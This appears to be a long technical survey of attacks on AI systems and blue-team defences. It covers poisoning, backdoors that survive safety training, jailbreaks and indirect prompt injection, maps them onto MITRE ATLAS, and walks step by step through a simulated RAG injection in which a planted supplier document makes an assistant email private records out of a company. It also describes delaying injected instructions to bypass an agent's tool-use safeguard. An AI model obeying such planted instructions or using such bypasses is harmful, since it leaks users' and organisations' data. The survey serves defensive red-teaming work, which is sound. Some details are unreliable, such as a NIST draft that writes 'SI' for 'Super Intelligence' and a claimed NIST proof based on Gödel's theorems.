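# Red teaming and blue-team mitigation of adversarial AI: input sanitisation, adversarial retraining and robust model versioning compared

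## How AI systems are attacked and where defenders can intervene

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A machine-learning model consists of many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model's answers fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules or checks them one by one, so attackers have openings that ordinary software does not offer. They can corrupt the examples, copy the finished model, or search for inputs on which the learned rules fail. AI systems also share the weaknesses of the servers and networks they run on, but those belong to conventional computer security.

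Many organisations look for such weaknesses by attacking their own systems first. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary. The red team shows what works for the defenders as well as what breaks. The blue team defends over a significant period in realistic operating conditions, while a neutral white team referees. NIST's *blue team* entry also records a second usage, in which the blue team examines a customer's network and recommends repairs, often before any red team arrives. A blue team for AI needs both skills, because spotting an attack on a model and repairing the model are separate tasks.

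### From data collection to daily use

Anyone who can add examples to the data that developers collect can attempt data poisoning, the corruption of training data to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on the field, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model for everybody from poisoning that changes its answer on a few chosen inputs. The crude method is to flip labels, for instance by marking spam as legitimate mail. "Clean-label" attacks alter only the examples, which suits an attacker who can submit files to a malware-sharing service but cannot control how the service labels them. Large models are easier to poison because their developers gather text and images from all over the internet. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains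 can change what the next developer downloads.

Documented cases are few, and the best known involve systems that keep learning after release. Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter.

Attackers can also use training to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had picked. Developers can also inherit a backdoor, since many start from a model that someone else has trained. Researchers have built backdoors that persist when the new owner trains the model further,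 even when that training is meant to make the model safer.

Once a model is in service, outsiders can try to steal it through model extraction, in which they send many queries and use the answers to infer details of the model. They generally can't make an exact copy, but a substitute that performs similarly on the same task may be enough. Vassilev and colleagues treat extraction mainly as a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who has a copy can study it at leisure. Related privacy attacks recover training data or determine whether it included a particular person's record.

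Once deployed, a model is exposed to evasion attacks, in which attackers feed it adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. Laboratory attacks use refined mathematical methods, but real attackers often use simpler ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. A red team that tries only the refined methods would miss these simpler attacks.

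Two further attacks are specific to language models. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that makes a model break its rules, for example by asking it to play a character to whom the rules do not apply. In prompt injection, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model should treat as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. This is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, a flaw similar to the one behind decades of attacks on databases. The victim is often the user, who may have asked for a summary of a page without knowing that a third party had hidden instructions in it.

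Attacks can do more damage when the target is an agent, a system in which a language model takes actions such as browsing or running code and then reads the results. An attacker can hide an instruction in any of those results, and an agent that obeys it can delete a file or send a message. NIST asked for advice on securing agents and received over 80 substantive replies in March 2026, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The request covered prompt injection, poisoning, backdoors and the possibility that a model does damage without any tampering, by pursuing a badly specified goal. The institute's first takeaway from the replies was that NIST should extend its existing framework rather than build a new one.

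### The adversarial example, formally

Let f be a classifier with parameters θ, and let x be an input that f classifies correctly as y. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that measures how badly the model's answer fits the correct label, and training works by lowering it. An adversarial example for x is an input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ y.

The first keeps x′ within a distance ε of the original, and the second requires the answer to change. To find such an input, the attacker turns training on its head. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker varies the input to make the loss as large as possible within the permitted distance:

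maximise L(θ, x′, y)  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

If the loss rises far enough, the model's answer changes. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t replaces the second condition with f(x′) = t and lowers the loss for t instead.

The subscript p determines how distance is measured. With p = ∞ the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance, and with p = 0 it is the number of pixels that differ. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 255, p is ∞ and ε is 8, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 levels, which a person will hardly notice.

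Why should so small a change matter? A linear model makes the arithmetic visible. Its score is the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and an attacker who moves every xᵢ by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, each number contributes only 0.0003, but together they move the score by about 45. Deep networks are not linear, yet over such short distances many of them are close enough for the same trick to work. The fast gradient sign method applies it in a single step:

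x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a change to the input raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the input back inside the permitted region. Another possible explanation, which Vassilev and colleagues mention, is that models rely on features of images that predict the label well but mean nothing to human eyes.

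The definition fits images best, because words do not vary continuously and a malicious program must still run after the attacker alters it. Two inputs can also have similar meanings but look very different. Researchers got chatbots to give harmful information by drawing a forbidden word in ASCII art, though the same chatbots refused when the word was in plain English. A jailbreak need not stay close to any original input, so there is often no ε to state.

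### What the attacker knows

The gradient in that formula depends on the model's parameters θ, so an attacker needs access to them, called white-box access, to compute it directly. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial system, but testers assume it anyway to test the system against the worst case, including an attacker who knows what defences are in place.

With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers. If these include confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can still vary the input to trace the boundary between labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. "Gray-box" cases fall between black-box access and full knowledge of the model, such as when an attacker knows a model's design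 but not its parameters.

An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by training a substitute model, attacking it with full white-box access, and trying the results on the real target. An attack built on one model that also succeeds against another is said to transfer. Attacks can transfer because models that learn the same task tend to draw overlapping boundaries between classes. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection this way, in a case listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Attacks on language models can transfer too. Some strings of text optimised on models with public parameters also make closed models break their rules, even though outsiders can reach those models only through an interface. Keeping parameters secret therefore makes an attack more laborious, but defenders cannot count on it to do much more.

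### NIST's classification

NIST has been sorting these attacks for some years. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, produced a first draft with the non-profit research organisation MITRE, and the AI 100-2 series replaced it from 2023. The 2025 work by Vassilev and colleagues belongs to that series. Its successor is now in draft: NIST (2026) released SP 2400-102 on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The new edition, Hamin and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, keeps the established dimensions, which are the kind of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It concentrates on attacks on agents, which now have an index of their own. (Readers may stumble over its vocabulary: the draft writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, where earlier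 editions wrote "AI".)

The 2025 edition names four attacker goals: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results (a violation of integrity), extracting private information and, with generative models, enabling misuse that the owner has tried to prevent. It classes model theft as a privacy violation. An attacker's capabilities are what they can access or alter, and their knowledge of the system ranges from full (white-box) to minimal (black-box).

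| Attack | Stage | Usual goal | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data collection and training | Unavailability or wrong results | Part of the training data |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Wrong results | Training data, code or parameters, and later an input with the trigger |
| Model extraction | Use | Private information | Queries to the model |
| Evasion | Use | Wrong results | The input |
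| Jailbreak | Use | Misuse | The user's prompt |
| Prompt injection | Use | Unavailability, wrong results or private information | A document or other resource that the model reads |

The last column is the most useful for a blue team, because an attack fails if the attacker loses the control it depends on. To use a backdoor planted through poisoned data, an attacker must control some of the training data and, later, an input to the model. Defenders can therefore stop the attack by finding the poisoned examples before training or by catching the trigger in the input.

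### Where the three defences act

None of the defences has the kind of proof that supports modern cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues describe most of them as empirical, adopted because they appear to work and liable to fail when attackers find new methods. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports a security model in which defenders continuously monitor and update AI systems. A blue team should therefore expect to repeat its work. In the notation above, a deployed model computes f(x) with parameters θ, and each defence acts on a different part of that expression.

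Input sanitisation alters, filters or blocks the input x before the model acts on it, for example by rewording a prompt or having a second model screen it. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a team can add a filter to a running service without retraining the model. Sanitisation can address evasion, jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoor triggers, and sanitising training data addresses poisoning. But attackers can target a screening model directly, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

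Retraining changes the model's parameters, θ. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks against a model while they train it and teach it the correct response to each. Adversarial retraining further trains an existing model on attacks found since its release, which lets developers train a red team's findings directly into the model. Generating the attacks makes adversarial training computationally intensive, and the resulting classifier is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

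Versioning determines which θ is in service. A model version is one identified state of the parameters, together with the data, code and settings that produced it. Versioning covers two rather different defences. One is record-keeping, which lets a team roll a service back to an earlier version. Rollback suits damage introduced by an update. The attackers in the Gmail case relied on the filter learning from their emails during its continual updates, and designers of detectors for industrial plants run a similar risk when they retrain on data gathered during operation. If retraining lets in poisoned data, the team can return to a sound earlier version, but rollback does not fix a weakness that the earlier version shares.

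The other defence is to make new versions that resist attacks built on old ones. A thief who has copied a model keeps white-box access to that copy permanently, but the owner can deploy a different model in the hope that attacks prepared on the stolen copy will not transfer to it. Retraining on the same task may not be enough, because the new model is likely to learn many of the same decision boundaries, so the owner has to make the versions differ deliberately.

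## What a threat matrix records and what it leaves out

Before choosing among these defences, a team has to decide which attacks to expect. Many teams start from MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). ATLAS is a threat matrix, a table with attackers' goals (tactics) across the top and the methods that serve each goal (techniques) underneath. Alongside the table, MITRE lists mitigations, which are possible defences, and case studies, which describe particular attacks.

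### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

The threat matrix takes its design from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Attacks on machine learning had no such catalogue. Accounts of them were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders. MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors produced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020 to bring these accounts together. The ATLAS website followed in June 2021, initially with 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021).

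MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, lists 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to ATT&CK tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data, and carry the matching ATT&CK number. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how an attacker can reach a model, from sending it queries to holding its parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or crafting adversarial examples.

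ATT&CK is still much larger than ATLAS. Its section on business networks has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques (narrower variants of a technique) and 178 groups of attackers, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. The two catalogues can also become inconsistent. ATT&CK split its "Defense Evasion" tactic in April, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, but the July release of ATLAS still had the original tactic.

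ATLAS has grown quickly in recent months. The figures for September 2025 come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and those for November come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. For May 2026, CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques, or about 170 entries including sub-techniques. The number of mitigations comes from EC-Council, which certifies security staff.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
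|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The July release is slightly larger still. It adds at least one sub-technique, in which an attacker tampers with the part of a model file that assembles prompts without changing the parameters.

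Much of the recent growth came from a project that MITRE ran with 16 companies, among them Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies, with particular attention to language models and agents. The growth therefore reflects what contributors chose to work on as well as what attackers were doing. MITRE now publishes a release every month, so any cited total should name its release.

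### One technique and one case study

The entry for prompt injection shows what a technique record contains. It opens with an identifier, AML.T0051, and a name, "LLM Prompt Injection". According to the description, an injected prompt can give an attacker a first foothold in a system, and its effect can last a whole session. Other fields give the kinds of system at risk (generative and agentic AI), the creation date (October 2023), the date of the last change (May 2026) and the maturity level ("Realized").

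MITRE lists three sub-techniques of prompt injection: direct, indirect and triggered. The previous section used the term only for the indirect form. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the prompt. In the triggered form, the attacker's text takes effect when something happens in the victim's environment, such as the arrival of an email. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaks, which have a separate entry, so a red team that reports "prompt injection" should name the sub-technique.

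ATLAS keeps mitigations and case studies as separate records, linked to the techniques they concern. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS, shows two mitigations for direct prompt injection. One is to log what passes through the system, which may help a team notice an unsafe prompt but will not stop it. In a linked case study, dated February 2026 and labelled an exercise, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used instructions in a web page to establish command and control through the AI agent OpenClaw. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences meant to connect attacks with countermeasures, but its page on *LLM Prompt Injection* had no such connections in 2025.

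A case study puts techniques in order. In one that CyberDefenders outlines, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model in 2020 that allocated cloud resources automatically. The team left the code alone and worked entirely through queries:

1. It sent the model queries through its normal interface. ATLAS calls this "AI Model Inference API Access".
2. It used the answers to build a working copy ("Train Proxy via Replication").
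3. It searched the copy for inputs that the copy handled wrongly ("Craft Adversarial Data", and specifically "Black-Box Transfer").
4. It sent those inputs to the real model, which approved resources that it should have denied ("Evade AI Model").

A blue team can ask at each step of such a sequence what it would have noticed and what it could have blocked. A limit on queries would have slowed the first two steps. Adversarial training might have made the last step fail, and so might a new model version that differed enough from the copy. An alarm designed to catch changes to code would have missed every step.

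This case was an exercise, although EC-Council and CyberDefenders both describe the 57 case studies as "real-world". MITRE (2023) is more careful, saying in its fact sheet that ATLAS draws on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams. Its example of an observed attack is the defeat of a facial-recognition system at a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million.

### How much evidence stands behind a technique

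To make this distinction visible, MITRE added the maturity field in September 2025. MITRE defines three levels:

- **Feasible**: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: a red-team exercise or other demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized**: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS has 77 techniques numbered up to AML.T0090, not counting sub-techniques. Of these, 37 are Realized, 36 Demonstrated and 4 Feasible. Fifteen of the Realized techniques, including phishing and the use of stolen accounts, apply only to what MITRE classes as enterprise systems. An exercise that starts with the attacker already able to access the model therefore skips a good part of what real attackers are known to do.

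The field also helps a red team choose between variants of an attack. For adversarial examples, MITRE rates manual changes to an input as Realized, but the three optimisation methods (white-box, black-box and transfer) as only Demonstrated. These ratings fit the phishing study described earlier. A team that wants to imitate a criminal should start with crude manual edits and save projected gradient descent for testing the worst case. Among privacy attacks, extracting a model is Realized, while working out whether a particular record was in the training data is only Feasible.

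A single incident is enough for the "Realized" label, however, so the label doesn't distinguish a one-time attack from a daily one. Some labels also look out of date. "Deepfake-Assisted Phishing" is still marked Feasible, though its entry cites a reported fraud in which the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to an imitation of its finance chief. A technique may also have a higher level than its variants, as with prompt injection, which is Realized as a whole but only Demonstrated in its indirect form. Cunningham and Dotter present the website's new maturity filter as a way to set priorities, but a team that used it to hide everything below Realized could miss indirect injection, which is the main worry for any agent that reads web pages.

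### Where the mitigations fit

The three defences compared here cover only part of MITRE's advice. The first 23 mitigations, which MITRE had published by 2024, sort as follows.

| Defence | ATLAS mitigations |
|---|---|
| Input sanitisation | Input restoration; adversarial input detection; guardrails for generative AI; guidelines for generative AI; sanitising training data |
| Retraining | Model hardening; safety training of generative models |
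| Versioning | Code signing; verifying files by checksum; controlling access to stored models and data; validating models |
| None of the three | Limiting published information; limiting the release of models and data; giving less detailed outputs; limiting queries; controlling access to models in production; combining several models; using several kinds of sensor; restricting library loading; encryption; vulnerability scanning; serving models from the cloud; training developers |

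Some of these placements are debatable. "Guidelines" are instructions that the operator adds to the user's prompt or the system prompt, so they change the model's input without removing anything harmful. Combining several models resembles making versions that differ, but the models run together instead of replacing one another.

Of the three defences, versioning matches the matrix's mitigations least closely. A checksum or digital signature shows that nobody has altered a model file, and validation can reveal a backdoor before release. Both help a team decide whether to trust a version. But the 23 mitigations omit two uses of versioning: rolling back to an earlier version, and replacing a stolen model with one built to resist attacks prepared on the copy.

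Twelve of the 23 mitigations fall outside all three defences. Most of these limit what an attacker can find out or reach, and they often take few resources to implement. For instance, a cap on queries hinders both model copying and black-box searches for adversarial examples, without any retraining. MITRE links that cap to ten techniques, but links model hardening, its entry for adversarial training, to only two.

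The links record which techniques a mitigation applies to, not how many attacks it stops, so we cannot conclude from them that a query limit is five times as useful. In one machine-readable copy of the list, every link is tagged "almost-certain", whether the mitigation is encryption, staff training or input filtering, so the tag does not help anyone choose between defences.

### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

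OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes ranked lists of the ten most important risks in a given kind of software. One covers applications built on language models and another, from December 2025, covers agents. These lists suit a developer who wants to know which weaknesses to deal with first. ATLAS suits a red team that wants to know how an attacker would proceed and whether anyone has done it before. (NIST's taxonomy, described earlier, is more use for settling what to call an attack.)

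The same attack can appear in a different form in each catalogue. Prompt injection (LLM01) is the first item on OWASP's 2025 list for language models. The first item on its list for agents is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do. The personal reference site *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* matches both items to two ATLAS techniques, prompt injection and the hiding of prompts by means such as invisible text or encoding. Because one OWASP item can cover several techniques, a team that has "dealt with LLM01" may have tested only one of them.

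The vocabularies also differ. According to a summary hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, OWASP treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, whereas ATLAS lists it separately. A red team and a blue team working from different lists should agree on definitions before they compare results.

### Does covering the matrix make a system secure?

Security teams often colour in a matrix to show the techniques for which they have a test or a defence, and report the coloured share as their coverage. 90% coverage does not mean 90% protection, because the share depends on which techniques the catalogue lists. ATLAS had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 and about 170 in May 2026. A team that had covered every entry in September and then changed nothing would have fallen from 100% to roughly 66% coverage eight months later. Its earlier score did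 not account for attacks still missing from the catalogue.

A coloured cell can also represent very little protection. The entry for jailbreaks alone describes nine common strategies, including role-play, translation and slow escalation over many messages. It also covers automated searches and changes to the model's parameters. Either a filter that catches one well-known role-play prompt or a defence that withstands all of these attacks would justify colouring the cell. Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group raised the same problem with ATT&CK in a talk listed in the programme of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, arguing that most users stop at the technique and so lack the procedural detail that real defence requires. MITRE's research centre, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, now has a method for measuring the depth and effectiveness of detection "beyond an ATT&CK heatmap", according to its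 *Blog Posts*.

Even a perfect score for depth would not show how often each attack happens or how much damage it does. ATLAS has no such figures, and its case studies can't supply them because they cover only what people chose to publish or submit. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about successful attacks. MITRE has tried to ease this with a scheme for sharing anonymised reports of AI incidents, and *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) sets out plans to add more real-world observations to ATLAS. More reports would make the catalogue more realistic, but estimating a rate would also require knowing how many systems were exposed and how many attacks failed.

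Defenders of ATLAS can fairly argue that it was built for planning and that planning without it is worse. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by a technology consultancy, reports that, contrary to the usual complaint, teams without a shared vocabulary are the ones that, in the firm's experience, overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, because a blue team can more easily reproduce a finding with an identifier, a maturity level and a known sequence of steps than a loose report that "the chatbot can be tricked". Case studies also include steps that specialists tend to forget, such as stealing a password before attacking the model.

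A threat matrix can be a useful source of questions even if it should not be used as a score. To keep that benefit, a team can record more than a colour in each cell by adding the exact procedure it tried, the model version it tested, how many attempts succeeded, and the ATLAS release it used.

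## Designing a realistic attack simulation

ATLAS lists techniques one by one, but an attacker has to make several work in a row. To build a simulation from this list, a red team chooses a target, an attacker and a sequence of steps, and decides in advance what counts as success.

In a hypothetical example, a company gives its employees an assistant built on a language model. The assistant searches an index of company documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It can also send email on an employee's behalf. An outsider plants a document for the assistant to read, and the attack succeeds if private data leaves the company.

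Similar attacks have worked on real products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract data with a single crafted email, without the victim clicking anything. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* is even closer to the example: researchers emailed an agent that handled customer messages and got it to send them its customer records. The target was a replica of an agent built by the consultancy McKinsey, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). Its reviewer is generally suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but found this one sobering.

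### Start from the damage and map the system

Microsoft's AI red team describes every attack by its system, actor, methods, weakness and impact. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises starting with the impact and working backwards, because a team that starts with attack methods may find tricks that would hurt nobody. To anticipate the impact, Microsoft's team asks what the system can do and where people use it. The same model is a greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

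In the example, the impact is the loss of private data, and the email tool makes it possible. The team then maps the system and marks its trust boundaries, the points where information passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The assistant has three:

- Suppliers upload files through a web portal, and the index takes them in alongside the company's own documents.
- Passages from the index enter the model's input next to the employee's question.
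- The email tool carries text written by the model out of the company.

The map should also include ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application that was vulnerable because of an outdated component unrelated to AI. An attacker could upload a malicious video file to reach the service's internal resources.

### Choose an attacker

The simulation needs a specific attacker, since "a hacker" is too vague to test. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend an explicit profile of the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, drawn from reports of real attacks and the system's own logs. The attacker in the example works alone for a week. They have no account inside the company, but they can read its public website and upload files to the supplier portal. They have even less than black-box access because they can't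 query the assistant, and they will know the attack has worked only if an email arrives in their mailbox. They could still rehearse on a similar product of their own and hope the attack transfers.

Before the test, the red team and the company agree on rules of engagement, which set its scope and limits. Sinha and colleagues expect the company to state the outcomes it wants and give testers legal protection, and they expect the red team to stay within bounds and disclose its findings responsibly. Here the rules might require the team to steal only invented customer records, each containing a unique marker, and to send them only to a mailbox it controls. The rules should also cover cleanup because, according to MITRE's data, planted prompts can persist for a long time and affect several users and tools. The team should therefore work on a copy of the index or remove its document afterwards.

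### Select techniques and put them in order

For each step, the team looks for a technique that this attacker could use, preferring those with a higher maturity level. The MITRE data for July 2026 give the following sequence.

| Step | ATLAS technique and maturity | Where the company could stop it | Evidence for the blue team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The outsider learns that the assistant reads suppliers' files | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets, AML.T0064 (Demonstrated) | Publish less about the assistant | The public pages that gave it away |
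| 2. They write a document that likely questions will bring up | Retrieval Content Crafting, AML.T0066 (Demonstrated) | Nowhere, since they work on their own computer | The document, under restricted access |
| 3. They upload it to the portal | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, AML.T0093 (Demonstrated) | Screen uploads or hold them for review | Time, account and checksum of the file |
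| 4. The index takes it in | RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070 (Demonstrated) | Keep outsiders' files in a separate index | The index entry |
| 5. An employee's question retrieves it, and the model follows its instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, AML.T0051.001 (Demonstrated) | Screen retrieved text; train the model to ignore instructions in it | The model's full input and output, and the model version |
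| 6. The assistant looks up private records | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases, AML.T0085.000 (Demonstrated) | Restrict what the assistant can search | Search terms and the records returned |
| 7. The assistant emails them to the outsider | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0086 (Realized) | Check the recipient; ask the employee to approve | The tool call, the mail log and the message received |

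The last step also falls under the broader technique "AI Agent Tool Invocation" (AML.T0053, Demonstrated). In a January post, Microsoft (2026) describes a control for this step, in which its Defender product checks each tool call before the agent carries it out.

Only step 7 has a Realized technique. The same outsider could instead steal an employee's password by phishing, which is also Realized, and read the documents directly. Sinha and colleagues say AI red teams often fail by ignoring easier paths, so the report should mention the phishing path, even though testing it would reveal little about the assistant.

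A step's maturity rating can also depend on how the team classifies it. If the assistant fetched suppliers' files with a search tool instead of an index, the closest entry to step 4 would be "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning", which is rated only Feasible. The outsider would do the same thing in both cases, so a low rating is a weak reason to drop a step that the system map shows to be open.

The table also shows at which steps each defence can work. Retraining the model can help only from step 5 onwards, when the model first reads the document. Rolling back to an earlier model version would leave the document in the index, where it could be retrieved for later questions, unless the team also restored the index.

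### Fix the success criterion before the first run

A usable criterion for the example is that a marker from an invented record reaches any place outside the company without an employee's approval. A vague criterion such as "the assistant behaved badly" would leave the two teams arguing over every transcript. The criterion covers any outside destination because data can leave by routes other than email. In a technique MITRE calls "LLM Response Rendering", the model's answer includes an image from the attacker's server, and the image's web address carries the private data out when the employee's screen loads it.

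The criterion also needs a time limit. Some agents refuse to use certain tools while processing untrusted text, and "Delay Execution of LLM Instructions" bypasses this safeguard by telling the model to wait for the user's next request. A test that stopped after one answer would record this attack as failed, so the team might let each conversation run for three questions.

The simulation design must also define what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is one new conversation while the planted document is in the index, conversations in which the assistant never retrieves the document count as failed attempts, and nobody can quietly leave them out. Employees who have not seen the document should supply the opening questions, because the red team may write questions that suit its own attack.

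Testing whether a model will help with hacking requires more judgement. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tells graders to score the request before they read the answer, because the same request looks more malicious after a dangerous answer than after a harmless one. Graders score the answer separately for how much closer it brings the user to causing harm.

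### Run the attack repeatedly and record every step

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so one success or failure shows little. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible and recommends a series of runs. The team should keep the model version and settings fixed across these runs. The next section covers the statistical question of how many runs are enough.

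Suppose the team makes 100 attempts. The assistant retrieves the document in 60, the model follows the instructions in 30 of those, the search finds a private record in 24, and the email gets out in 18. The attack success rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.18.

The blue team can use the four factors to compare repairs. If a filter halves the rate at which the model follows the instructions, overall success falls to 9%. If a check on recipients reduces the last factor from 0.75 to 0.10, success falls to 2.4%. Both estimates assume that the outsider doesn't change the attack in response, which an adaptive attack tests.

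The blue team needs records of failed attempts as well as successful ones. If the assistant retrieved the document but never sent the email, the logs should show which control stopped it, or whether the model failed to follow the instruction. If no control stopped it, the same attack may succeed after the next model update.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, say that organisations should track each problem the red team finds, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair has not caused a new one. They consider red teaming without this loop performative. In the example, the blue team would repeat the 100 attempts after each repair, and the red team would then try to defeat the repair.

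### MITRE's emulation playbooks

Building a simulation like this from scratch takes a lot of work, and MITRE has begun to write reusable ones. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project that recently expanded ATLAS also produced guidance and a structure for emulation playbooks, which explain how to reproduce a known kind of attack. The first scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up software automatically from written instructions, so a team can rerun a scenario with a different model.

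A blue team could run the same attack before and after a change of model, which would help with regression testing. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and to add plugins for Caldera, its platform for automating simulated attacks. Cunningham and Dotter give no success rates for the playbooks. A generic playbook can't include a particular company's supplier portal or rules about email recipients, so the team would still have to do its own mapping.

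### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from more than 80 red-team operations, which covered over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. They don't report success rates or compare ways of running a red team, so the review is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

The most practical lesson from these red-team operations is that simple methods often work when combined. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a system's internal functions. It then used a prompt injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote all the prompts by hand. In another operation, a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the same requests appeared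 as text on an image.

The right attack methods also depend on the model. A small model may not understand instructions hidden in an encoding such as base64, so testing it with them would waste time. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to jailbreak. A red team therefore can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model makes the assistant safer.

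Microsoft built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates and scores attacks, because testing by hand could not keep up with the number of products. But Bullwinkel and colleagues want people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine. They also want testers who know other languages and cultures. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a later step towards this, in which Microsoft formed an alliance with outside researchers, universities and regional experts.

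Their design advice is to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output and can reveal any private information in that input. For the company assistant, that means planning as though step 5 will sometimes succeed and putting at least one reliable control after it.

### What automated red teaming has measured

In 2026 a red team can hand much of its work to an AI agent. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) tested an agent built by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. An operator described the objectives in ordinary English, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them and wrote up the results. The target was Meta's language model Llama Scout, and the 68 goals involved harmful or biased content. In about three hours the agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials.

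The headline success rate of 85% is too high. It is based on 573 "findings", but only 401 attacks (59.5%) ended in a full jailbreak and another 20 in partial compliance. The model refused in the remaining 253. Excluding the 152 low-severity findings leaves 421, exactly the number of full and partial jailbreaks, so the scoring seems to have counted 152 refusals as findings. Even the 59.5% is a rate per attack, and each attack involved about 11 trials on average.

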